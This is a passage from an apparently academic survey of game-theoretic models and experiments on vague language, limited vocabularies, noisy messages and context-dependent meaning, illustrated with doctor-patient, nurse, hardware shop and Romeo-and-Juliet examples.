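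A speaker can be unsure how a listener will respond even if the listener understands every word. Suppose all patients know "mild" and "severe", half also know "moderate", and half of the doctors know which patients do. A patient who knows all three words and says "mild" gets a dose of about .17 from a doctor who knows her vocabulary, and about .22 from a doctor who isn't sure whether she knows "moderate".

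### What each knows about the other's knowledge

The problem can remain even if the doctor learns that the patient knows "severe", because the patient may not know that the doctor has learned this. Blume and Board (2013) study such cases in *Higher-Order Uncertainty About Language*. Their first example has five equally likely situations, which can be described with the earlier story of "severe" and silence.

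| Situation | Patient's cutoff |
|---|---|
| She lacks the word, but the doctor thinks she may have it | none |
| She has the word, but the doctor is unsure | .549 |
| The doctor knows she has it, but she is unsure whether he knows | .549 |
| She knows that he knows, but he is unsure whether she does | .510 |
| He knows that she knows that he knows, but she is unsure of this | .510 |

In the last four situations, the pair would do best with a cutoff of 1/2. But in the third, the patient can't rule out a doctor who would respond to silence with a higher dose, so she raises her cutoff. In the fourth, the doctor still thinks she may have raised it, and she takes his response into account. The distortion shrinks with each step but doesn't vanish. Blume and Board prove that with two words and squared loss, this holds in every informative equilibrium in which the "high" word never becomes the "low"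 one. A speaker with both words uses the best cutoff only if her vocabulary is common knowledge, meaning that she and the listener both know it, both know that they both know it, and so on without end.

More knowledge of this kind doesn't always reduce the distortion. In another of their examples, a customer at a hardware shop can always say "saw" and may also know the term "bow saw". The three kinds of customer are equally likely, and the clerk and customer receive the same payoff.

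| Customer wants | Clerk shows a wide selection | Clerk shows a hacksaw and a bow saw | Clerk shows a hacksaw | Clerk shows a bow saw |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A bow saw | 7 | 9 | 0 | 10 |
| A hacksaw | 7 | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| General information | 7 | 0 | 6 | 0 |

If it were common knowledge that the customer knew both terms, she would say "bow saw" only when she wanted one, and the average payoff would be 8.67. But if most customers don't know the term "bow saw", a clerk who isn't sure whether a customer knows it responds to "saw" with a wide selection. The best use of "bow saw" is then for a customer who knows the term to say it whenever she wants a particular saw, and for the clerk to fetch both kinds, which gives an average payoff of 8.33.

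In Blume and Board's model, each further level of mutual knowledge is much less likely than the one before it. Each player therefore expects the other to be at the lower of the two levels that seem possible, and uses the code suited to that level. As a result, the pair keep using the less efficient code no matter how many levels of mutual knowledge they reach.

The average loss is nevertheless small. If one customer in a hundred knows "bow saw", the shortfall of a third of a point affects only that customer, so it lowers the average by about .003. Blume and Board show that under common interests the loss from higher-order uncertainty becomes negligible as the receiver's probability of guessing the sender's vocabulary correctly approaches one. The sender can use whatever code would be best if her vocabulary were common knowledge, and the receiver can respond as if his guess were right. They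 then do worse than under common knowledge only when he guesses wrongly, and an optimal equilibrium must do at least as well as this.

For any particular conversation, a larger vocabulary can help. Blume (2018), in *Failure of common knowledge of language in common-interest communication games*, finds that the players may be unable to guarantee the best action in every state even when both know that the sender has enough messages to report everything. Some equilibrium does guarantee it if she has enough messages relative to the number of states of knowledge she believes the receiver thinks she might be in. Giovannoni and Xiong (2019), in *Communication under language barriers*, show that letting the sender send several messages instead of one can also help, because the players can then reproduce any equilibrium outcome of the same game without language barriers.

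### When interests differ

A missing word can help people whose interests conflict. Suppose every patient wants a dose .3 higher than the doctor thinks right. If they all know "severe", they all want to say it, and the doctor learns nothing. But if about 13 per cent lack the word, silence no longer implies that the patient needs little, and the doctor responds to silence with a dose of .3, which is what a patient with t = 0 wants. Patients who know the word now stay silent when t is below about .13. The doctor's expected loss falls from .083 to .070, and the patients gain by the same amount on average.

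Blume and Board prove that with squared loss and uniform states, some pattern of missing words always lets the players do as well as they could with the best neutral mediator. The improvement depends on how many people lack the word. In this example, the doctor's loss would be about .076 if half of the patients lacked it.

Higher-order uncertainty can be much more damaging when interests differ. In an example from Blume and Board, times are equally likely to be good or bad. The sender knows which and sends a message, and then both players decide whether to invest. In good times, each gets 3 if both invest and 1 if both stay out. If only one invests, the investor loses 10 and the other gets 2. In bad times, any investment makes both players lose 9 or 10, while each gets 1 if both stay out. If everyone knows that the sender has two messages, both players can invest in good times and stay out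 in bad times, for an average payoff of 2 each.

Suppose instead that the sender may have only one message, which conveys nothing because she always has to send it. A receiver who thinks this is likely stays out. A sender who thinks the receiver may believe this also stays out. But in good times she gets 2 instead of 1 if he invests, so she would send any message that might persuade him to. A receiver one level up realises this and ignores her messages. The argument repeats at every finite level, so nobody ever invests and the average payoff is 1. Unlike in the saw shop, the loss remains even if the receiver is almost certain to guess the vocabulary correctly.

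The collapse happens because the sender is tempted to encourage an investment that she won't match. Blume and Board also give payoffs under which a sender who stays out gains nothing if the receiver invests. With these payoffs, messages are useless at low levels of mutual knowledge but can become effective at higher ones.

### Not understanding and misunderstanding

Speakers sometimes use words they don't understand. Hagenbach and Koessler (2019), in *Partial Language Competence*, give the example of a French tourist who points at a Chinese menu. If three quarters of the dishes are rice and the rest noodles, she expects rice with probability 3/4 wherever she points. In Blume and Board's model she couldn't choose an item, because she lacks the words. Hagenbach and Koessler find that common interests don't guarantee the best outcome in their model either, even when the players could reach it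 if they knew each other's competence.

Blume (2025), in *Correlation through Language Games*, distinguishes a listener who does not understand two messages from one who misunderstands them. The first can't tell the messages apart and so has to respond to both in the same way, while the second can tell them apart but may swap their meanings.

Blume studies both failures in the game of Chicken, in which each player can yield or hold firm. Each player gets 4 if both yield and 0 if neither does. If only one yields, that player gets 2 and the other gets 5. When the players understand each other perfectly, they can use their messages as a joint coin toss to decide who yields. They then average 3.5 each, the most they can get in any equilibrium that treats them equally.

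Now suppose one player is a physician and the other a lawyer, and each has a one-third chance of not understanding the other's terms. Each sends a random term from their own field, and the combination determines who should yield. A player who doesn't understand the other's term can't work out who should yield, and so yields. As a result, both players yield at the same time in a third of plays, and their average payoff rises to 11/3, or about 3.67.

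Misunderstanding can have the opposite effect. In another equilibrium that Blume constructs, one player challenges the other to repeat a message. With these payoffs, the other player understands the message 60 per cent of the time, and then repeats it and holds firm. The challenger yields after recognising the correct reply, but misreads it a third of the time and also holds firm. As a result, neither player yields in a fifth of all games, and the average payoff is only 2.8.

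The Chicken example shows why it matters whether listeners know that they have failed to understand. The physician and the lawyer can respond cautiously, but the challenger can't tell whether he misread the right reply or the other player gave the wrong one. The players in Chicken have no state to report, so the example doesn't show how a short vocabulary should divide up the states.

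## Theory: when sender and receiver want different things

When sender and receiver want different outcomes, extra words may be useless because the receiver won't believe them. Blume and colleagues illustrate this by changing the payoffs in Lewis's lantern game. Suppose the sexton likes to exaggerate by one step. When the troops go by land, the sexton gets 9 if Revere raises the sea alarm and 8 if Revere raises the land alarm. When the troops stay at home, the sexton gets 9 if Revere raises the land alarm and 8 if Revere goes home. Revere still gets 8 for the right response, but only 5 if he overreacts by one step. Every other mistake gives both of them 0.

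With two lanterns the sexton has a signal for each movement, but he can't use all three honestly, because if Revere believed him, the sexton would signal "sea" whenever the troops went by land. The game does have an equilibrium that needs only one lantern, in which he uses one signal for both land and sea and another for home. Revere responds to the first signal with the sea alarm, which gives him an average payoff of 6.5, compared with 4 from the land alarm.

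### How many words a biased sender can use

Crawford and Sobel study this problem for states on a line. In a version of the earlier painkiller example, the patient needs a dose t between 0 and 1 and knows every word, but she always wants b more than the doctor thinks right. If he gives dose a, he still loses (a − t)², but she loses (a − t − b)². She can't credibly report her exact need, because if the doctor believed her, she could get the dose she wanted by claiming to need t + b.

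Each word still covers an interval, since anyone who needs more than a patient who prefers the higher of two doses also prefers it. The doctor responds to each word with the midpoint of its interval. Let tₙ be the boundary between two neighbouring words. A patient exactly at the boundary must find the two doses equally good, so the dose she wants, tₙ + b, lies halfway between them:

tₙ + b = ½ · [(tₙ₋₁ + tₙ)/2 + (tₙ + tₙ₊₁)/2].

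Rearranging gives

tₙ₊₁ − tₙ = (tₙ − tₙ₋₁) + 4b.

Each interval is therefore 4b wider than the one below it. If the lowest has width w, the widths of N intervals add up to Nw + 2N(N − 1)b, which must equal 1. Since w has to be positive, an equilibrium with N distinct words exists only if

2N(N − 1)b < 1.

Crawford and Sobel prove that there is an equilibrium for every number of words from one up to a maximum. The theorem is correct, but their proof contained mistakes, which Kono and Kandori (2021) fixed in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982)*.

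If b is .05, the left-hand side is .6 for three words and 1.2 for four, so the patient can use at most three. They cover needs from 0 to .13, .13 to .47 and .47 to 1. The boundaries are as sharp as under common interests. But words for greater needs cover wider ranges, even though all needs are equally likely.

With n words, up to the limit, the doctor's expected loss is 1/(12n²) + b²(n² − 1)/3. The first term comes from having only n words, and the second from the conflict of interest. The patient's expected loss is always b² higher than the doctor's, as Wolitzky notes, so on average both prefer the more informative equilibrium.

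| Words available | Doctor's loss, common interests | Doctor's loss, b = .05 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | .0833 | .0833 |
| 2 | .0208 | .0233 |
| 3 | .0093 | .0159 |
| 4 | .0052 | .0159 |
| 10 | .0008 | .0159 |

A third word would reduce the loss by about one third for a patient who has two. After that, only closer agreement helps. If b fell to .04, a fourth word would become usable but would reduce the loss only from .0135 to .0132. In general, a second word is useful only if b is below 1/4, a third only if b is below 1/12, and a tenth only if b is below 1/180. A short vocabulary therefore limits communication mainly between people who want nearly the same thing.

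The best code under common interests is no longer an equilibrium. If three words covered equal thirds, a patient who needed slightly less than 1/3 would use the middle word to get a larger dose. Even in the equilibrium with three words, patients who need between .13 and .18 use the middle word and get a dose of .30, although the lower dose of .07 is closer to what they need. *Intentional Vagueness* (Blume and Board, 2008) describes such senders as engaging in deception. The doctor knows they do this and allows for it when choosing the dose.

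Conflict does less harm if the possible needs are well separated. Suppose they are 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4, all equally likely. With four words, the patient can report her need exactly as long as b is at most 1/8, because claiming the next need up would give her a dose no closer to the one she wants. If she has only two words, the best code under common interests uses one for the two lower needs and the other for the two higher ones. That code is also an equilibrium for b up to 1/8, so within this range only the shortage of words prevents her from reporting her need exactly.

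### Why an unreliable messenger can help

When the sender and receiver have the same interests, losing messages can only do harm. Roger Myerson constructed an example in which it helps a sender and receiver whose interests differ, and *An Example Where Imperfect Message Transmission Helps* (2007) gives the payoffs. States A and B are equally likely, and the receiver chooses X, Y or Z. Each cell lists the sender's payoff first.

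| | X | Y | Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| State A | 2, 3 | 0, 2 | −1, 0 |
| State B | 1, 0 | 2, 2 | 0, 3 |

1. Without information, the receiver chooses Y. The sender then averages 1 and the receiver 2.
2. Suppose the sender has a reliable carrier pigeon and releases it only in state A. The receiver chooses X if it comes and Z if it doesn't. But in state B the sender would then get 1 by releasing the pigeon and 0 by keeping it, so she would release it in both states and the receiver would learn nothing.
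3. Now suppose the pigeon arrives only half the time. If it arrives, the receiver still knows that the state is A and chooses X. If it doesn't, the probability of A is 1/3, because the pigeon may have been on its way. Y and Z are now equally good for him, so he may as well choose Y.
4. In state B the sender now gets 2 by keeping the pigeon and an average of 1.5 by releasing it, so she keeps it.

The sender's average payoff rises to 1.5 and the receiver's to 2.25. If the pigeon were more reliable, the receiver would prefer Z when it didn't arrive, and the sender could no longer keep to this code.

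Blume, Board and Kawamura (2007), in *Noisy talk*, find the same effect in Crawford and Sobel's model. In their main version an error replaces the message with a random one, but they explain that losing the message has the same result. When b is .1, a patient whose messages always arrive can use only two signals. If one message in 126 fails to arrive, the patient can use three, counting silence as one.

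| Need | Signal | Dose if it arrives |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to .04 | silence | .10 |
| .04 to .32 | first word | .18 |
| .32 to 1 | second word | .66 |

Patients who choose to stay silent need only .02 on average, but the doctor gives .10 when he hears nothing because some silences are lost messages from patients who need much more. A patient who needs .04 wants .14, which is halfway between the dose for silence and the dose for the first word, so she is willing to stay silent. If no messages were lost, silence would lead to a dose of .02 and she would use the first word instead.

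The doctor's expected loss falls from .0308 to .0300. Blume, Board and Kawamura separate this change into three parts. The finer division of needs would by itself reduce the loss to .0280. Not receiving the information in the messages that disappear raises it by about .0004. It rises by another .0015 because the doctor cannot tell patients who chose silence from those whose messages disappeared.

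This improvement requires a third signal. If the patient could only say one word or stay silent, losing messages would make the outcome worse at this level of conflict. A small vocabulary can therefore prevent people from benefiting from noise, even when it would be large enough without noise.

The best amount of noise reduces the doctor's loss to b(1 − b)/3. No neutral mediator passing messages between the two could reduce it further.

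| Bias b | Usable signals without noise | Doctor's loss without noise | Doctor's loss with the best noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| .05 | 3 | .0159 | .0158 |
| .10 | 2 | .0308 | .0300 |
| .125 | 2 | .0365 | .0365 |
| .25 | 1 | .0833 | .0625 |
| .40 | 1 | .0833 | .0800 |

Noise helps most at the level of bias where reliable messages just stop working. At that level, b = .25, it is best to lose one message in ten. At certain other levels, such as .125, noise doesn't help at all. In the earlier example of patients who wanted a dose .3 too high, a 13 per cent chance of losing the word "severe" would have changed the doctor's response to silence exactly as the missing vocabulary did.

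Noise is worse when the players agree but have no unused messages. Blume, Board and Kawamura consider equally spaced states between 0 and 1, with one message for each state. With eleven states, if random errors replace more than one message in nine, the sender can no longer report every state. The doctor would move every dose so far towards the middle that a patient in the second-lowest state would do better to claim the lowest. A large enough stock of unused messages solves this problem, because errors then usually produce messages that nobody sends on purpose.

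### When randomising helps

Lipman's theorem that randomising never beats the best precise language requires the sender and receiver to have common interests. De Jaegher and van Rooij, in *Strategic Vagueness, and appropriate contexts*, give an example where interests differ and the theorem fails. Juliet is equally likely to love Romeo or merely be fond of him. Romeo can act as if she loves him, act as if she is a friend, or hedge. In each pair of payoffs, Juliet's comes first.

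| | Acts as if loved | Acts as a friend | Hedges |
|---|---|---|---|
| She loves him | 3, 3 | 1, 0 | 0, 2 |
| She is fond of him | 1, 0 | 0, 3 | −1, 2 |

If "I love you" always meant love, Juliet would say it even when she was only fond of Romeo. A precise language therefore conveys nothing in equilibrium, and Romeo hedges. But suppose she always says "I love you" when she loves him, and says it half the time when she is only fond of him. When Romeo hears it, he thinks she loves him with probability 2/3, which makes him indifferent between acting as if she does and hedging. If he does each half the time, Juliet is indifferent between the two messages when she is only fond of him. Her average payoff rises from −.5 to .75, and Romeo's from 2 to 2.25.

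Her language is vague in Lipman's sense, and it does better than any precise one. But De Jaegher and van Rooij find the equilibrium unsatisfactory, because both players have to randomise in exactly the right proportions although neither has any reason to.

They show that noise can replace the randomising. In one version, which draws on earlier work by De Jaegher, unreliability is a costly signal. Suppose "I love you" fails to arrive two thirds of the time and "I like you" one third, and Romeo hedges if he hears nothing. A Juliet who loves him will risk saying "I love you" because she has more to gain from it, while a fond Juliet gains nothing by switching to it, so both versions of Juliet are honest. Romeo averages 2.5 and Juliet 0.33. Both do better than with no communication, though Juliet would prefer the equilibrium with randomising.

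This works only if Romeo knows how unreliable each message is. Otherwise Juliet could claim to be using an unreliable channel but send a clear "I love you". De Jaegher and van Rooij also concede that such noisy signals are very hard to connect with ordinary language, and they think an unseen context is more plausible.

In their example, Romeo and Juliet go on a date before she speaks. Whatever her feelings for him, she is equally likely to have an excellent time or a merely nice one. She says "I love you" if she loves him, or if she is fond of him and had an excellent time. Romeo observes only how much he enjoyed the evening. He believes that she loves him if his evening was merely nice, and hedges if it was excellent.

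Juliet's enjoyment doesn't affect which action is best for either of them, so by Lipman's second theorem she could ignore it if they had common interests. Here their interests differ, and her enjoyment makes her words credible, but only because Romeo can't see it. If he knew that her evening had been merely nice, "I love you" would prove that she loved him, and a Juliet who was only fond of him would then say it too.

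The example is weaker evidence about context than it first appears, because Romeo's evening tells him nothing about Juliet's. The two evenings therefore work like independent coin tosses and give the same result as the randomising equilibrium. De Jaegher and van Rooij find that the players can't make use of a correlation between the evenings if each has only two possible outcomes. They argue that more complicated shared contexts must allow it, but don't construct an example. De Jaegher (2003), in *A Game-Theoretic Rationale for Vagueness*, had earlier looked to correlated play to explain why vagueness might be efficient.

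### Choosing a message that is easy to mistake

In Blume and Board's *Intentional Vagueness*, the sender can't remove noise from language but can choose how much it matters. Suppose three quarters of patients need a full dose (1) and the rest need none, but every patient wants half a dose more than she needs. Each patient describes her pain on a scale from 0 to 1, and the doctor's impression of it is normally distributed around what she meant, with a standard deviation of 1/2. He gives a dose equal to the probability, given his impression, that she needs the full one.

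Patients who need the full dose always say 1. The others could distinguish themselves most clearly by saying 0, but in equilibrium they say about .26. They want a dose of 1/2, so they would gain by saying a higher number if the doctor expected 0, or a lower one if he expected .52. When they say .26 and the doctor's impression is exactly .26, he thinks both needs are equally likely and gives the half dose they want.

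Such a patient is intentionally vague in Blume and Board's sense, because she doesn't send the message the doctor would most like her to send, but she isn't vague in Lipman's sense. If her bias were small enough, she would say 0. In a stable equilibrium, where small departures correct themselves, a larger bias makes her move closer to the other patients' message. Blume and Board prove this only for two types of sender. They expect no equally simple result with more types, where one type's adjustment can change another's incentives.

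Intentional vagueness requires a rich vocabulary. If the patient could say only 0 or 1, she would say 0 when she needed nothing, because the doctor would give half a dose at an impression of about .22, which is closer to 0 than to 1. Without the words between 0 and 1, the doctor would therefore learn more, and the patient would also be better off on average.

Noise can allow communication or prevent it. Let θ be the share of patients who need the full dose. Without noise, patients can report honestly only if the bias b is at most 1/2, while with noise some communication is possible whenever b is below θ. If θ is .75 and b is .6, patients cannot report honestly without noise, but some communication is possible with it. If θ is .1 and b is .3, patients can report honestly without noise, but cannot communicate at all when the noise has a standard deviation of 1.

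### Context and honesty

An unseen context can also make a biased sender's statements credible by changing what she is comparing. Wolitzky describes an example by Archishman Chakraborty and Rick Harbaugh in which a seller has two goods and a buyer will take at most one. The buyer's value for each good, and for buying nothing, is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. Only the seller knows the values of the two goods, and she wants to sell one of them but doesn't care which.

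The seller can credibly say which good is better, but not that the first good is excellent, because she would always say so. After a recommendation, the buyer expects the recommended good to be worth 2/3, so he buys it with probability 2/3, compared with 1/2 if he learns nothing. Either recommendation gives the seller the same chance of a sale, so she has no reason to lie.

If the first good's value is the feature and the second's is the context, this language is literally vague. The seller recommends a first good worth .6 when the second is worth .3, but not when it is worth .8. With two messages, a literally precise seller would have to talk about one good alone, and the message that made that good sound better would always attract more sales. Her recommendation is credible because its meaning depends on the context. However, she is indifferent between the two messages. If she privately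 earned slightly more from one good, she would recommend it regardless of its value, so Wolitzky considers it unclear whether such equilibria are robust.

Context-dependent messages can also work when the nurse with one box on her form and the doctor want somewhat different things. Suppose she gets 1 if the doctor makes the right decision, and an extra β whenever he comes. When an adult has a temperature of 39 °C, she gets 1 by leaving the box blank and β by ticking it. As long as β is below 1, her literally vague code, with cutoffs of 38 °C for newborns and 40 °C for adults, still works perfectly. If β is above 1, she wants him to come every time, and he learns nothing from her ticks.

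A hospital might try to keep the nurse honest by inspecting the records afterwards and penalising false ticks. The cheap-talk models have no inspections, so what follows is an inference from the nurse example. An inspector who sees a tick and a temperature of 39 °C can't tell whether the nurse truthfully reported a newborn or falsely reported an adult. The results below assume that β is above 1 and that the penalty for a proven false tick is large.

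| Inspector sees | False ticks the nurse can get away with | Doctor's success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | all | 1/2 |
| Temperature only | adults from 38 to 40 °C | 3/4 |
| Temperature and age | none | 1 |

When the inspector sees only temperatures, the nurse ticks the box for every patient at 38 °C or above. The doctor then does no better than with a fixed cutoff, so letting the meaning vary with age no longer helps. The inspector has to know patients' ages as well as their temperatures to restore the advantage.

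Blume and Board mention a different kind of deniability in connection with work by Steven Pinker, Martin Nowak and James Lee. In that work, speakers choose indirect words, such as an invitation to come up for coffee, because the listener may interpret them in more than one way, and they speak less directly when there is more conflict. In the nurse's example, the doctor correctly interprets her tick as a request to come. Her excuse depends on the patient's age, so anyone who later finds the age in the records can check the excuse.

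## Experiments with people

People may find it hard to use words that change meaning with context, because the speaker needs several rules instead of one and the listener has to expect this. Lim and Wu used a laboratory game to test whether people can do it. The game is much like the problem of the nurse with one box on her form.

### Two scores and one decision

Suppose Alice and Bob are assessing a job candidate. Alice observes a score for ability, A, and Bob observes one for personality, B. Each score is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The committee's chair, Charlie, should hire the candidate if A + B is at least 100. Alice can tell Bob only that A is high or that A is low, and Bob can then tell Charlie only that B is high or that B is low. Charlie doesn't hear Alice. All three get 1 if he decides correctly and 0 if he doesn't. (In the experiment there was no candidate, only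 the two numbers, and Charlie chose between "UP" and "DOWN".)

Bob's score, B, is the feature, and Alice's message is the context. Alice should say "high" when her score, A, is above 50. A then has an even chance of being above 75, so the total is more likely than not to reach 100 if B is above 25. Bob should therefore call B high if it is at least 25 when Alice said "high", but only if it is at least 75 when she said "low". For example, he should call a personality score of 40 high for an able candidate but low for a less able one.

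With these cutoffs, Charlie is right 87.5 per cent of the time.

1. Suppose Alice said "high". If B is above 50, the total is always above 100, and Charlie is right to hire.
2. If B is below 50, the total reaches 100 with probability B/50. Bob sends the message that is more likely to lead to the right decision. He is almost never wrong when B is near 0 or 50, and wrong half the time when B is near 25. On average over this range, he is wrong a quarter of the time.
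3. B is below 50 half the time, so the overall error rate is 1/2 × 1/4 = 1/8. By symmetry it is the same when Alice says "low".

If Bob instead always uses a cutoff of 50, he says "low" for every B below 50. After Alice says "high", Bob's "low" is wrong half the time on average, so the error rate doubles to 1/4. No other fixed cutoff does better when Charlie hears only Bob. The game also has an equilibrium with this 75 per cent success rate, in which Alice's messages are meaningless and Bob ignores them, so equilibrium does not require the players to use the context.

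Lim and Wu varied the game in three ways. In some versions, Charlie also heard Alice. In some, he had a third option, which was right when the total was between 80 and 120, so "UP" was right only at 120 or above and "DOWN" only at 80 or below. In others, Bob sent recommendations instead of descriptions. The 138 subjects, all undergraduates in Hong Kong, played in groups of three. Each group played one version for 21 rounds with the same partners and roles, and seven or eight groups played each version.

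| Charlie's options | Charlie hears Alice | Bob's messages | Expected success, cutoff always 50 | Expected success, best cutoffs | Observed success |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two | no | descriptions | 75% | 87.5% | 83.6% |
| Two | yes | descriptions | 75% | 87.5% | 81.6% |
| Two | no | recommendations | 75% | 87.5% | 85.7% |
| Three | no | descriptions | 55% | 63.5% | 54.2% |
| Three | yes | descriptions | 78% | 78.5% | 73.8% |
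| Three | no | recommendations | 55% | 63.5% | 51.2% |

With two options, the groups came close to the best possible rate. With three options, they did no better than if Bob had ignored Alice, and in two of the three versions they did significantly worse. In one of those two versions, Charlie has three options and hears both messages. The groups had little to gain there, because Bob's best cutoffs, 45 and 55, are only half a percentage point better than a single cutoff of 50.

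In the other two versions with three options, letting the cutoff vary should have added 8.5 points. The success rates fell short partly because Charlie, who should never choose the middle option when he hears only Bob, chose it between 24 and 43 per cent of the time, depending on the message and the version. If he had always responded optimally to Bob's actual messages, the success rates would have been 58.3 per cent with descriptions and 56.0 per cent with recommendations. These are only slightly above 55 per cent, so Bob's messages must also have contributed to the shortfall.

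Recommendations did no better than descriptions. The difference was about two percentage points in favour of recommendations with two options (p = .52) and three points in favour of descriptions with three (p = .49). This suggests that the literal meaning of "B is high" did not cause problems when Bob had to use the message more loosely. But the comparison with three options is harder to interpret, because Bob's recommendations there were "Don't take UP" and "Don't take DOWN", which may have encouraged Charlie to choose the middle option.

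### How strong the evidence is

The best evidence that people used the context is the success rate in the basic game, with two options and one audible message. If Bob ignores Alice, the group can't expect to succeed more than 75 per cent of the time, whatever Charlie does. The groups succeeded in 83.6 per cent of about 150 rounds, roughly two and a half standard errors above that limit, assuming the rounds are independent. Lim and Wu's test, which compares groups, gives p = .0004.

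Their direct test of Bob's messages is weaker. For each range of B, they took the share of Bobs who said "low" after Alice said "low", and subtracted the share who said "low" after she said "high". If Bob uses the best cutoffs, this difference is 1 when B is between 25 and 75 and 0 otherwise. In the basic game the difference was positive in the middle range but not significantly so (p = .136). It was significant at the 5 per cent level only in the version with two options where Charlie heard both messages (p = .04). Lim and Wu also count the results for the two versions with recommendations as support, although the p-values were .052 and .059. They chose the range to test in each version by looking at graphs of the same data, which makes the p-values too low.

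In the last round, players stated the cutoffs they would use or expected Bob to use. The cutoffs after "low" were significantly higher than those after "high" in four of the six versions, including the basic game. This suggests that players understood the code, but the test combines Bob's own cutoffs with his partners' beliefs about them.

With so few groups, failing to find a difference is weak evidence that there is none. Lim and Wu can't reject the hypothesis that the groups with two options reached the ideal 87.5 per cent, and they take this as evidence that the theory predicts behaviour well. But in the version with three options and descriptions, where the groups succeeded 54.2 per cent of the time, they can't reject either the ideal of 63.5 per cent (p = .43) or the 55 per cent expected from a fixed cutoff (p = 1).

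In the version with two options where Charlie hears both messages, the benchmark of 75 per cent is too low, because it assumes that a Bob who ignores Alice would use a cutoff of 50. If Alice and Bob each say "high" when their own score is above 33⅓, and Charlie chooses "UP" only if both say it, they succeed 83.3 per cent of the time, although both words have fixed meanings. Even if Alice keeps her cutoff at 50, they can reach 81.3 per cent if Bob always uses 25 and Charlie chooses "DOWN" whenever Alice says "low". The observed rate of 81.6 per cent is therefore not evidence of context dependence by itself, and any such evidence has to come from Bob's messages.

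In the same version, listeners found the code hard. Bob's message already takes Alice's into account, so Charlie should follow Bob and ignore Alice. But Charlie followed Bob's "high" only about 52 per cent of the time, and his "low" about 75 per cent. These figures seem to cover only the rounds in which Alice had said the opposite, since otherwise the groups couldn't have succeeded as often as they did. Charlie made the same mistake as the doctor who knew that a patient was an adult and allowed for it a second time. The mistake became less common with practice, and in the last three rounds the figures were 63 and 100 per cent. In two earlier sessions, subjects played 20 rounds without hearing Alice and then 20 with both messages. Lim and Wu describe their behaviour in the second half as almost perfectly consistent with the theory.

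The experiment gives reasonable evidence that people can let the meaning of a word depend on context when the decision is simple and they play repeatedly with the same partners. As Lim and Wu acknowledge, it doesn't show that ordinary languages are vague for this reason.

### Short words that depend on shared history

People can also rely on their past conversations as context. In *Cultural Conflict and Merger Failure*, Weber and Camerer studied what happens when a new listener wasn't part of those conversations. Their subjects could use any English words, but they earned more for finishing quickly, so long descriptions cost them money.

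Each "firm" had a manager and an employee with the same 16 photographs of offices. In every round, the manager had to get the employee to pick out eight of them in the right order. Both earned a dollar minus a third of a cent for each second they took. They played 20 rounds, swapping roles after each one. One pair started by describing a photograph as two men and a woman looking at what seemed to be PowerPoint charts, with details of their hair, ties and positions. Several rounds later, they just called it "PowerPoint". Other pairs called the same photograph "Guy hunching" or "Woman sitting, smiling".

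The average time fell from 249 seconds in the first round to 48 in the last. The experimenters then merged two firms, and a manager from one firm described the photographs to two employees, the old partner and a newcomer from the other firm.

| Rounds | Average time |
|---|---|
| First round of all | 249 seconds |
| Last five before the merger | 52 seconds |
| First after the merger | 130 seconds |
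| First five after the merger | 111 seconds |
| Next five | 61 seconds |

All 11 merged groups were slower in the first five rounds after the merger than in the last five before it. Groups that had three members from the start were as fast as pairs, so the extra listener wasn't the cause. The old partner slowed down too, taking 114 seconds in the first merged round compared with the newcomer's 146, because the manager had to explain things the old partner already knew. One pair had named a photograph after a professor whose class they both took. The newcomer had never heard of him, so the manager had to find another description.

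Unlike the speaker in Suzuki's model, the manager knew that the listener had missed the context and could use longer descriptions. The merged groups therefore lost time. A nurse with only one box on her form could not have added a longer description, so she would have caused wrong decisions.

People underestimated the difficulty of merging. Before the merger, subjects saw both firms' past times and guessed the merged group's average time. They guessed 69 seconds, but it took 86, and 33 of the 43 guesses were too low. In a follow-up, Feiler and Camerer (2010), in *Code Creation in Endogenous Merger Experiments*, had subjects bid for the extra payment they would need to join a merged group, and put the two lowest bidders in it. The bids were fairly accurate overall, but the people who joined the merged group were too optimistic. If organisations choose mergers in this way, the people who go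 ahead will tend to be those who most underestimate the difference between the two codes.

### Inventing a code from a few letters

The pairs of office workers could start from English, but Selten and Warglien (2007), in *The emergence of simple languages in an experimental coordination game*, gave their 152 subjects no shared language. Two players at separate computers saw the same list of figures, such as a circle with a cross inside it, and each assigned a string of letters to every figure. In each round the computer picked a figure and a sender. If both players had assigned the same string to that figure, each earned 10 units, and the sender paid 2 or 3 units for each letter used. After every round, the players learned whether they had succeeded and could change their codes. The list of figures grew during the 60 rounds.

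Players in every version began with two letters, but in one version they later had three, while in the others they had four and then six. By the end, 5 of 19 pairs with up to three letters had a common code, compared with 28 of 57 pairs with up to six. The difference is suggestive at best (p = .069, one-tailed). Selten and Warglien also added the extra letters only after seeing how badly the first version had gone.

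Strings could be longer than one letter, so in principle two letters were enough to name everything, though the small alphabet made words longer and more expensive. Selten and Warglien think the difficulty was mainly mental. With few letters, an orderly code has to reuse them in different positions. For example, R could mean "circle" in first place and "star" in second, just as the digit 3 means thirty in 37 and three in 73. The position is a context that both players can see perfectly, and the code is completely reliable once they have it. But the subjects seemed to find such codes very hard to devise. No pair with the small alphabet ended up with a code that gave each shape and each insert its own symbol and combined the symbols in a fixed order.

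People with more letters could build codes of that kind without giving any letter two meanings. These codes weren't especially common or profitable while the same figures recurred, since arbitrary short names worked well enough. They became valuable when new figures appeared. In a second session, 17 pairs had to name 36 new combinations of shape, insert and colour, each shown only once. The five pairs whose codes combined symbols for the features averaged 635 units, and the other 12 pairs averaged 211. Each of the five earned more than any of the 12.

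Pairs also did better when one player mostly kept their code while the other adapted. If both players adapt at the same time, they can swap codes and still disagree. Having only one player adapt avoids this problem, whatever code they are trying to agree on.

### Saying only what the context leaves open

Winters, Kirby and Smith (2018), in *Contextual predictability shapes signal autonomy*, varied the context. A sender had to tell a receiver which of four images to choose. The images came from a set of 16, in four shapes and four colours. The 60 pairs first learned made-up words for four of the images. Since these four differed in both shape and colour, a word such as "nunuki" could mean the shape, the colour or both. The sender could then type anything except words from a real language. Each pair played 96 rounds and learned after each one whether the receiver had chosen correctly.

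For half of the pairs, the four images always had the same colour and different shapes. For the others, shape distinguished the images in half of the rounds and colour in the other half. In each group, half of the senders could see all four images and half saw only the one they had to describe.

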